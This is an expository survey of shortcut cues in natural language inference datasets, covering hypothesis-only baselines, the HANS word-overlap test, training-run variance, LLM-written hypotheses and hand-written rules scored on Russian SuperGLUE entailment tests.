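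The differences are smaller in MultiNLI. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) sampled 2,750 training pairs for *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*. Neutral hypotheses averaged 11.0 words, entailed ones 9.7 and contradictory ones 9.4. The standard deviation within each label was at least four words, so the distributions overlap heavily.

Some SNLI workers made entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of the entailed pairs, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs. If the labels are equally common, a rule that labels all such pairs "entailment" applies to about 3% of the dataset and is right on 96% of the pairs it applies to. In RTE-1, by contrast, very high overlap was a sign of non-entailment.

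### The "hard" items

Gururangan and colleagues then divided each test set into Easy items, which fastText had labelled correctly without the premise, and Hard items, which it had got wrong. They trained three of the best NLI models of the time on the full pairs and scored them on both parts. The table leaves out the mismatched MultiNLI results, which are similar to the matched ones.

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI matched, all | Easy | Hard |
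|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

They conclude that the models "rely heavily" on clues in the hypothesis, and that researchers had overestimated progress on the task. The gaps of 20 to 30 points suggest that the clues helped. But fastText got every Hard item wrong by definition, so a model that used only the same clues would get nearly all of them wrong too. DIIN got 72.7% of the Hard items in SNLI right, so it must have used other information, most likely the premise.

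Gururangan and colleagues also attribute most of the models' success to Easy items. On SNLI these supply 72% of DIIN's correct answers, but they make up 67% of the test set. Some of the gap between Easy and Hard scores may come from doubtful labels. If a label is wrong, the clues will often suggest a different one, so the item ends up in the Hard set and a good model's correct answer counts as an error.

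Deleting the Easy items wouldn't produce a clean dataset. Removing the contradictions that contain "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral or entailed hypotheses, so it would become a clue to those labels. The deletion would also remove useful examples, such as those that depend on knowing that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing clues across labels, as Niven and Kao later did with warrants.

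### Datasets that crowd workers did not write

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in two of them. In the five "judged" datasets, researchers generated or paired the sentences automatically and people supplied only the labels. The three "recast" datasets are automatic conversions of data from other language tasks.

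| Dataset | Origin | Pairs | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | written | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI (matched, validation) | written | 425,000 | 35.4% | 55.5% |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Add-one RTE | judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
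| SPR | recast | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| FN+ | recast | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| DPR | recast | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

SNLI has by far the largest gain, and SPR's is slightly larger than MultiNLI's. SPR's hypotheses follow templates, such as one stating that someone or something "was sentient" in an event. General knowledge is enough to tell that "experts" were sentient and "the campaign" was not. Poliak and colleagues consider this a different kind of clue because it reflects facts about the world rather than how annotators write.

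FN+ has a cruder clue, grammaticality. Its makers replaced words automatically, which produced ungrammatical hypotheses such as "That is the way the system creations", and these are usually not entailed. Poliak and colleagues checked 100 hypotheses that the classifier had labelled correctly, 50 entailed and 50 not entailed. They found that 88% of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with only 20% of the others.

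On four datasets the classifier gave every item the majority label. These are also the four smallest, with at most 10,000 pairs each, so it may have had too few examples to learn from. SICK, one of the four, supports this reading because, according to Gururangan and colleagues, Alice Lai and Julia Hockenmaier had already found in 2014 that features such as negation predict its labels well.

### Retrieved and translated hypotheses

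Vania and colleagues tested whether entailment datasets can be built without workers writing the hypotheses. They built two datasets the way MultiNLI was built, with premises from news and Wikipedia, and three in which workers only labelled sentence pairs that a program had found.

For two of these, the program took a sentence from a large collection of news or Wikipedia text and searched the collection for similar sentences, ranking them partly by how many words, names and noun phrases they shared with the first. For the third, it took matching Wikipedia sentences in English and one of five other languages, and translated the foreign sentence into English. Labelling costs less than writing, so the same budget paid for about 6,000 pairs instead of 3,000.

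The table shows the average overlap for each label in the training data. Overlap here is the number of distinct words the two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

| Source of hypotheses | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written, news | 23.5% | 18.4% | 18.1% |
| Written, Wikipedia | 31.2% | 23.4% | 22.7% |
| Retrieved, news | 46.6% | 21.8% | 23.0% |
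| Retrieved, Wikipedia | 52.7% | 31.7% | 29.7% |
| Translated, Wikipedia | 41.3% | 20.0% | 24.6% |

In the written sets, overlap is 5 to 8 points higher for entailed pairs than for the label with the next-highest overlap. In the others, the gap is 17 to 24 points, so overlap predicts the label much better. A search for similar sentences will turn up some near-copies, and a near-copy usually follows from the original.

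The clues in single words became less systematic. The words most strongly tied to contradiction include "never" and "any" in both written sets, but "census", "population" and "2010" in the retrieved Wikipedia set. Hypothesis-only models trained on the retrieved or translated sets did not beat the majority baseline on test items from the same set. Vania and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence that the sets are free of such clues, because the training sets were so small. The model trained on the written Wikipedia set didn't beat the baseline either, although that set contains the usual negation words.

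The written news set was the best training data of the five. RoBERTa models trained on it averaged 56.6% over nine NLI test sets, compared with 48.7% to 53.8% for the other four. Vania and colleagues conclude that crowd workers should keep writing hypotheses, despite the clues they leave.

### Hypotheses written by language models

Vania and colleagues also considered having a language model write the pairs, but warned that this might add biases that are hard to diagnose. Proebsting and Poliak tried it with three models from 2023: GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B. They gave each model the SNLI workers' instructions and a sample of the SNLI captions, then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the accuracies.

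| Test hypotheses written by | BERT trained on the same source | BERT trained on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 72% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 65% |
| Llama-2 70B | 91% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 88% |

The hypotheses written by all three models contained stronger clues than those written by crowd workers. Some of the clues are the same, since a classifier trained only on human hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on new human ones. Bad labels don't explain the difference, since Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's.

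The main difference is repetition. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in fewer than 45,000 contradictions. "Swimming" appears in about 12% of all GPT-4's pairs, and 92% of those pairs are contradictions, so using this word alone raises accuracy 10 to 11 points above always giving the same answer. In SNLI, "sleeping" adds one point. Ten words were enough for more than 60% accuracy on each of the three model-written sets.

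Some clues seem to come from the prompt. Its example of an entailed caption begins with "There", and 99% of the occurrences of "There" in Mistral's hypotheses are in entailed ones.

The set-up encouraged repetition because the models handled each caption separately, without access to the hypotheses they had already written. Proebsting and Poliak also used a single prompt and did not filter the output. A different prompt, a filter or a newer model might give more varied hypotheses. The results still show that accurately labelled data can contain clues, so anyone who generates NLI data this way needs to check for clues as well as label errors.

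### What a hypothesis-only score can and cannot establish

A hypothesis-only score measures how well the hypotheses in a dataset predict the labels, but not whether a model that receives both texts relies on those clues. Suppose 100 test pairs have the hypothesis "A man is sleeping", and 84 are contradictions and 16 are entailed. A hypothesis-only classifier that always answers "contradiction" scores 84%. A full model that ignores the premise also scores 84%, while one that checks whether the premise describes a sleeping man scores 100%. Editing every premise to describe a sleeping man makes entailment the correct label for every pair, so the model that ignores the premise drops to 0% and the one that checks it stays at 100%.

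Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) ran this kind of test on RoBERTa in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose 300 SNLI test items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, and edited the premises so that the correct label changed. In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she is in a lush green field, and in the edited one she is in the Sahara, so the correct label changes from contradiction to entailment.

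RoBERTa labelled 73% of the edited items correctly, so it was clearly using the premise in most cases, but it had scored 91% on the ordinary test set. Accuracy on the edited items was 90% where a contradiction became an entailment, 76% to 78% for four other types of edit, and only 42% where a neutral item became an entailment. The hypotheses in this last group still contained the kind of added detail that usually marks a neutral item, which may have misled the model. With 50 items per type of edit, the 42% has a standard error of seven points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference from the other types.

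Elazar and colleagues automated the test by swapping in a premise from a randomly chosen pair. The correct label is then almost always "neutral", or "not entailed" in a test with two labels. They counted how often the swap changed a model's answer, using only the items that the model had originally given some other label. Models trained on the RTE data changed 97% to 100% of these answers, but models trained on MultiNLI changed only 47% to 82%. They left out SNLI because its captions are so alike that a random pair is often not neutral.

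The MultiNLI models thus often kept an answer that the new premise could not support. Part of the reason may be that their training data contained no unrelated pairs, since workers wrote every MultiNLI hypothesis for its own premise. When Elazar and colleagues added random pairs labelled "neutral" to the training data, the share of answers that T5-large changed rose from 71.5% to 99.7%. Its accuracy on the ordinary validation set stayed at 89.3%, so it did not need to keep unsupported answers to reach that score.

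A failed hypothesis-only baseline can mislead as well, because a clue may become visible only when one combines the two texts. Feng and colleagues illustrate this by adding a meaningless code word to each premise (A, C or E) and each hypothesis (B, D or F):

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
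| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs once with each label. If a test contains only these nine combinations, a classifier that sees just one of the two texts can label at most a third of them correctly. A program that looks up both code words can label them all correctly without understanding either text.

Real data contain weaker versions of this. When Feng and colleagues gave their hypothesis-only BERT model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. Given the word "camera", for example, the model correctly labeled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because people in captions tend to smile at cameras. Vania and colleagues' retrieved pairs are a clearer case, since the hypotheses alone revealed little about the label but their overlap with the premise was a strong clue. As Elazar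 and colleagues point out, the random-premise test would miss a model that relied on such overlap. A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so a model that only counted shared words would change its answer and pass.

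## HANS: testing whether trained models follow the word-overlap rule

To expose a model that only counts shared words, researchers need pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) generated 15,000 such pairs for *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, plus 15,000 similar pairs in which the premise does entail the hypothesis. They named the test set HANS, for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems.

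### Three nested rules

HANS targets three surface rules. Each predicts "entailment" for every pair it covers.

| Rule | Covers a pair if the hypothesis is | Example where it is right | Example where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise, in any order | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" / "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
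| Subsequence | an unbroken stretch of the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" / "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" / "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" |

A constituent is a phrase or clause in the parse tree, a diagram of how the words of a sentence group together. In "The senator near the lawyer danced", the words "the lawyer danced" are adjacent but do not form a constituent, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near". Every constituent is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and every unbroken stretch consists of words from the premise. The constituent rule is therefore a special case of the subsequence rule, which is a special case of the lexical-overlap rule.

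### How the test set works

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One subsequence template pairs premises such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" with hypotheses such as "The actor ran". A program generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 30,000 in all. No example for a broader rule also falls under a narrower one.

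HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because the distinction between contradiction and neutral is often unclear in its examples. For instance, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge.

Nearly every noun in the HANS vocabulary is a plausible subject or object for the verbs around it, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis just because it is absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". Some items also depend on which constructions a verb allows. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can hardly learn this from training data in which "believed" is never followed by a clause. McCoy and colleagues therefore chose verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training set in each construction the item requires.

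A model that strictly follows one of the rules gets 100% on half of that rule's items and 0% on the other half. Its overall accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing, so overall accuracy alone does not distinguish following the rule from guessing.

### Four models trained on MultiNLI

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. DA matches words between the two texts and ignores their order. ESIM processes each text in order, and SPINN combines words into phrases according to a parse tree. Only BERT had first been trained on a large body of other text. The table gives the models' accuracy, with averages for the items where the rules are right and for all of HANS.

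| Model | MultiNLI | Rules right | Overlap misleads | Subsequence misleads | Constituent misleads | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 50% |
| ESIM | 77% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| SPINN | 67% | 95% | 2% | 6% | 11% | 51% |
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 16% | 4% | 16% | 55% |

All four models answered "entailment" for nearly every item. BERT did better than the others on lexical-overlap items where the correct answer was "non-entailment", but its accuracy varied with sentence structure. It got 39% of the conjunction items right, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" paired with the hypothesis "The presidents saw the tourists". It got 25% of items with prepositional phrases right, 18% of those with relative clauses, and 0% of those with passives or subject-object swaps.

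BERT was worse at conjunctions than even the 39% suggests. Its accuracy was only 77% on the conjunction pairs whose hypothesis does follow, so it answered "not entailed" for 23% of the pairs where that was wrong, compared with 39% of the pairs where it was correct.

The 0% score on swaps is surprising because Yoav Goldberg had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT probably had the grammatical information, but that MultiNLI contained too few examples for it to learn how that information affects entailment.

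People find HANS harder than MultiNLI too. On Mechanical Turk, 95 participants averaged 76%, compared with 92% for the same population on MultiNLI. The 76% excludes another 105 participants who failed at least one of ten simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. Some items are hard to read, such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", where "the doctors" at first looks like the object of "presented". An overlap rule doesn't explain the human errors, because participants were about as accurate on entailed pairs (75%) as on the others (77%), while BERT scored 97% and 12%.

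### How little the rule matters to a MultiNLI score

McCoy and colleagues also counted the MultiNLI training pairs that each rule covers. The training set has 392,702 of the corpus's 433,000 pairs. Each row's counts include those in the rows below it.

| Rule | Entailed | Not entailed | Rule accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89.2% | 0.62% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 94.7% | 0.34% |
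| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 94.5% | 0.27% |

Full overlap is even rarer here than in SNLI, where it occurs in about 3% of pairs. The 261 counterexamples are also weaker evidence against the rule than they appear, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn that such a negation signals contradiction and still apply the overlap rule to the remaining pairs, where the rule is right 94% of the time.

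Following the rule barely lowers a model's accuracy. A model that followed it and labelled all other training pairs correctly would mislabel only 261 pairs, or 0.07%. At the same rates, about 60 of the 9,815 pairs in the matched validation set would have full overlap, and the rule would mislabel six or seven of them. A score of 84% on that set has a standard error of 0.37 points, more than five times the accuracy lost by following the rule. Training therefore does little to discourage the rule, and a developer watching the validation score has little reason to reject it.

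For the same reason, the rule can explain very little of the score. By the gain formula, c × (a − d), the rule adds 0.0062 × 0.892, or 0.55 points, if the fallback gets all the covered pairs wrong, and 0.34 points if the fallback guesses at random among three labels. BERT scored 84%, nearly 49 points above the majority baseline of about 35%, and the strict overlap rule accounts for at most about half a point of that lead. Clues in the hypothesis alone are far more useful and can raise accuracy above 60%. A looser tendency to favour entailment when many words match could also add more than half a point, because it applies to many more pairs, but these counts do not measure it.

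### Training on counterexamples

If models adopt the rule because MultiNLI rarely contradicts it, adding counterexamples to the training data should help. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new items from the 30 HANS templates and added them to MultiNLI, which enlarged the training set by about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, ESIM scored at least 99% on each, and SPINN at least 90%. But DA scored only 26% on the lexical-overlap items where the rule gives the wrong answer, because a model that ignores word order cannot distinguish a sentence from the same sentence with its subject and object swapped.

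BERT's MultiNLI score rose from 84.1% to 84.4%, so solving HANS did not require a lower score on MultiNLI. DA's score fell by six points and SPINN's by three.

These gains could come from memorising the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues withheld six templates at a time from the added data and tested the models on those. BERT got 100% of the withheld subject-object swaps right, up from 0%. But when the added data included only entailed or only non-entailed passives, it got 0% of the other kind right, apparently because it had learned to label all passives alike.

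The added data also helped on comparative sentences from another dataset, although HANS contains no comparatives. On examples where word overlap suggests the wrong label, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short comparatives but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. The gain may have been smaller for long comparatives because most HANS sentences are short.

### One model, 100 training runs

Training the same model again can give a very different HANS score. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer, which turns BERT's output into a label. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MultiNLI validation set, but their accuracy varied widely on the HANS items where lexical overlap misleads.

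| Type of item | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |
| All five | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |

BERT's 16% in the original HANS results was thus one standard deviation below the mean for such runs, and its 0% on swaps was also atypical. The runs differed less on the narrower rules. They averaged 5% on examples where the subsequence rule gives the wrong answer and 13% on examples where the constituent rule does.

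The standard error calculated from the number of test items reflects variation from the choice of items, but not variation between training runs. For an accuracy of 19% on 1,000 swaps, it is 1.2 points, while the standard deviation between runs is 17 points.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many solutions that fit MultiNLI about equally well, so small differences at the start decide which one a run reaches. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that runs that fail on the misleading overlap items and runs that use grammar lie in separate regions of low training error.

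Following the word-overlap rule does lead to errors on a few MultiNLI pairs. All 100 runs got the same 526 validation pairs wrong, and some of these have high overlap without entailment. In one premise, a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle. The hypothesis swaps the two horses' names.

### Larger models and longer training

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, condense a model's reliance on overlap into one number, which they call HEUR:

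consistent-minus-inconsistent score = accuracy where the rule is right − accuracy where the rule misleads

A model that always follows the rule scores 100 points, and a model that is equally accurate on both halves scores zero. Bandel and colleagues calculated this score on the lexical-overlap part of HANS after one and six passes through the MultiNLI training data. Their figures are medians of six runs, so the score does not always equal the difference between the two columns before it. The last column is the average of those two.

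| Model | Passes | MultiNLI | Rule right | Rule misleads | Score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 | 50% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 | 53% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 63.5 | 59% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 14.6 | 75% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 89.7 | 55% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 21.2 | 87% |
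| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 18.4 | 91% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 4.2 | 96% |

Larger models and longer training both lowered the score, while accuracy on MultiNLI rose by only a point or two. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't show up in MultiNLI accuracy.

A low score does not prove understanding, however, because random guessing also scores zero. BERT-base's score fell from 93.7 to 18.5, but its average accuracy rose only from 50% to 53%. It had largely stopped following the overlap rule without learning to tell entailed pairs from the others. RoBERTa-base's score fell by a similar amount, but its average accuracy rose from 55% to 87%, so it had learned to tell them apart.

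Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from the few training pairs that contradict the rule. As indirect evidence, they measured how well models not yet trained on MultiNLI predict the words of new sentences. The large versions did 15% to 33% better than the base versions on improbable sentences, but only 4% to 8% better on probable ones.

The benefit of longer training is less certain. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, trained BERT-base for 20 passes instead of three, and its accuracy on all the misleading HANS items rose only from 29% to 33%. RoBERTa-base stayed at 48%. But Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, report that BERT-base improved significantly on HANS when they trained it for more than ten passes. The results are hard to compare because the three studies used different training settings, and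 Bandel and colleagues tested only the lexical-overlap items.

Larger models and more training didn't solve the problem for paraphrases either. Bandel and colleagues also used PAWS, a test with pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". The best model, ELECTRA-large after six passes through the training data, was right on 93.7% of the true paraphrases but only 42.0% of the other pairs.

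### The opposite bias at low overlap

HANS contains only pairs with full word overlap. Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI, tested them on all of SNLI, and sorted the pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. They merged the neutral and contradiction labels into "not entailed".

| Overlap | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
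|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 93.8% |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| 0% | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

The strong bias towards "entailment" that HANS exposes appears only at full overlap. BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs is 13% in the full-overlap group and 83% outside it. A single new word in the hypothesis is often enough to take a pair out of that group.

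Below 60% overlap, both models tend to predict "not entailed". Some of this may reflect the difficulty of the entailed pairs rather than bias. Recognizing that "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside" depends on what the words mean, whereas unrelated sentences are easy to reject. Merging neutral and contradiction into one label also makes the non-entailed pairs easier, because a model that confuses the two still gets credit. But the tendency covers a much wider range of overlap than the HANS failure, so it could affect many more benchmark items.

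Methods that reduce the HANS failure did not improve accuracy on entailed pairs with few shared words. One of them, product of experts, combines the main model with a small, weak one during training. The weak model learns the shortcuts, so the main model gains less from learning them. This raised BERT's accuracy on misleading HANS items from 29% to 62%, but lowered it from 98.5% to 71.6% on the other HANS items and from 84.2% to 80.0% on MultiNLI.

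Rajaee and colleagues also tested whether counterexamples explain why such methods work. One method gives a model extra training on about 66,000 MultiNLI pairs that a simpler model had failed to learn. Removing the counterexamples (non-entailed pairs with full overlap) from this set made no notable difference to the HANS results. The training experiment with HANS templates showed that direct counterexamples are enough to weaken a model's reliance on the rule, but they do not seem to be necessary.

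### Current language models

BERT-base still fails on HANS after standard training on MultiNLI. Across ten runs by Min and colleagues, its accuracy averaged 52%, and it answered "entailment" on 95% of the items. In *UNMASK* (2026), which presents an automatic method for finding shortcuts, BERT-base scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 9.5% on items where lexical overlap misleads. Training against the shortcuts that the method found raised the second score to 54.3%, though results varied widely between runs (±18.9 points).

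Large language models can attempt HANS from instructions or a few worked examples, without training on MultiNLI. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that its model, which has 530 billion parameters, scored 51.6% without examples and 73.2% with several. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 and Mistral models also did poorly without examples and much better with even one, and that the larger models did best. Small models can still fail when given examples. Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with one billion parameters, scored 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

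Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the HANS items without examples. It scored 82%, above the Mechanical Turk participants' 76% but well below the linguists' 97%. If all its errors were on misleading items, it got 36% of those wrong.

A second experiment gives a lower limit on how often GPT-4o made this error. When Min and colleagues added a formal representation of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o answered "not entailed" 1,759 more times and its accuracy rose to 87%, a gain of about 1,500 correct answers. This is only possible if it had wrongly labelled at least about 10% of the misleading items "entailed" before. GPT-4o therefore still made the error that HANS tests for on between about 10% and 36% of the misleading items, while BERT-base made it on nearly all of them. GPT-4o is more than two years old, so the best models of late 2026 probably do better.

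Word overlap still helps predict the label in new datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tests a rule that predicts entailment for the highest overlap, contradiction for the middle range and neutral for the lowest. The rule's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 57% before the developers filtered the data. On the hard version of the filtered set it was 40%, not far above what guessing among three labels would give.

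It is harder to establish whether current models use word overlap. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) measured how much of their above-chance performance models keep when the nouns are missing. Systems that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% of it on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose items people wrote to defeat earlier models. On 368 new items that no model could have memorised, all eight language models in the study kept more of their performance on items in MultiNLI's style than on items without the usual clues. The paper attributes this to shortcuts but does not establish whether word overlap is one of them. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), models tended to be more accurate on datasets with higher overlap between premise and hypothesis. Those datasets also tended to have shorter sentences, so overlap may not be the cause.

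Other studies examine the numerical representations that models compute for sentences. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that shares most of its words but differs in meaning. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the original's representation was often closer to that of the sentence with shared words than to that of the paraphrase. The effect weakened in later stages of processing but did not disappear. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) reports a similar result for swaps of subject and object. Among sentences with the same grammatical form, those with opposite roles had more similar representations than those with the same roles. A model may still answer correctly, since similarity between representations does not determine its answer.

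Recent models can also make the opposite error and reject an obvious answer that is right. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on practical questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The obvious answer, walking, is wrong if the car needs washing but right if the person only wants to buy a gift card. Each of the 100 questions had one version in which the obvious answer was wrong and another in which it was right. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the ten when the obvious answer was wrong, with essentially every answer correct, but it wrongly avoided the obvious answer in 18% of trials when that answer was right. It came fourth on the average of the two accuracies. These questions do not test word overlap, but they illustrate a risk in reporting only the misleading half of HANS, where a model that always answers "not entailed"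 would score 100%.

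## Hand-written overlap and length rules on three Russian entailment tests

The HANS experiments tested whether trained models behave like a simple rule. In 2021, Iazykova and colleagues tested simple rules directly by submitting them to a public leaderboard. The leaderboard scored their programs, which use no machine learning, on the same hidden test items as the language models.

### The benchmark and the method

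The leaderboard belongs to Russian SuperGLUE. Shavrina, Fenogenova and colleagues (2020), in *RussianSuperGLUE*, built its nine tests on the pattern of the English SuperGLUE, translating some and collecting others from Russian texts. Three of the nine test entailment. Iazykova and colleagues used version 1.1 of the benchmark, for which Fenogenova, Shavrina and colleagues (2021), in *Russian SuperGLUE 1.1*, list these sizes and measures:

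| Test | Labels | Training | Validation | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TERRa | 2 | 2,616 | 307 | 3,198 | accuracy |
| RCB | 3 | 438 | 220 | 438 | average F1 and accuracy |
| LiDiRus | 2 | none | none | 1,104 | Matthews correlation |

Iazykova and colleagues, who are native speakers of Russian, read through each dataset looking for regularities. For some tasks they also used ELI5, a tool that shows which words a trained classifier relies on. They proceeded as follows:

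1. Find a regularity in the training set, such as a word that goes with one label.
2. Apply it to the validation set, and keep it if it works there too.
3. Chain the surviving rules as if-else statements, trying different orders and keeping the one that scores best.
4. Give the pairs that trigger no rule a fallback label. They tried three fallbacks: the majority label, a random label with equal chances, and a random label weighted by how common each label is in the training and validation data.
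5. Submit the predictions to the leaderboard, which returns a score for each test.

They wrote separate rules for every dataset, including the benchmark's word-sense task. For each dataset they report the best-scoring combination of rules, but they don't say whether they chose it using validation or test scores. If they used test scores, the results are slightly too high.

### TERRa: eight rules and 307 validation pairs

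TERRa is the Russian counterpart of the RTE task. To build it, Shavrina and colleagues searched Russian news and fiction for sentences in which a verb such as "wrote" introduces a subordinate clause, then corrected the pairs by hand. In one premise, the author of a post writes in a comment that a sewer has burst, which entails the hypothesis that the author wrote about the sewer.

About 51% of the pairs are entailed, so the majority fallback is "entailed". The table gives the published coverage and accuracy of the eight rules. The pair counts are calculated from the coverage, and the last column applies the gain formula to each rule separately, using the majority fallback.

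| Rule | Predicts | Coverage | Pairs | Rule accuracy | Gain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis is an unbroken part of the premise | entailed | 1% | about 3 | 50% | 0 |
| Lemma overlap of 33% | not entailed | 11% | 34 | 69% | 4.2 points |
| Lemma overlap of 66% | entailed | 9% | 28 | 56% | 0 |
| Lemma overlap of 75% | entailed | 9% | 28 | 52% | 0 |
| Lemma overlap of 100% | entailed | 14% | 43 | 65% | 0 |
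| Premise under 29 words | not entailed | 45% | 138 | 58% | 7.2 points |
| Premise over 32 words | entailed | 45% | 138 | 60% | 0 |
| "Only" or "man" occurs | not entailed | 21% | 64 | 66% | 6.7 points |

The five rules that predict "entailed" add nothing alone, but they can help by labelling pairs before a less accurate rule does. If overlap and length are unrelated, about 19 of the 43 pairs with full lemma overlap have a premise under 29 words. The length rule would label these 19 "not entailed" and be right on about 35% of them, compared with about 65% for the overlap rule. Applying the overlap rule first would therefore label about six more pairs correctly, a gain of two points.

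The overlap percentages seem to be exact values. The 75% rule covers fewer pairs than the 100% rule, so it cannot mean "at least 75%". One third, two thirds and three quarters are common fractions when a hypothesis has only a few words, but no overlap rule covers an overlap of one half or four fifths. The rules therefore seem to describe particular groups of pairs more than a general relation between overlap and entailment.

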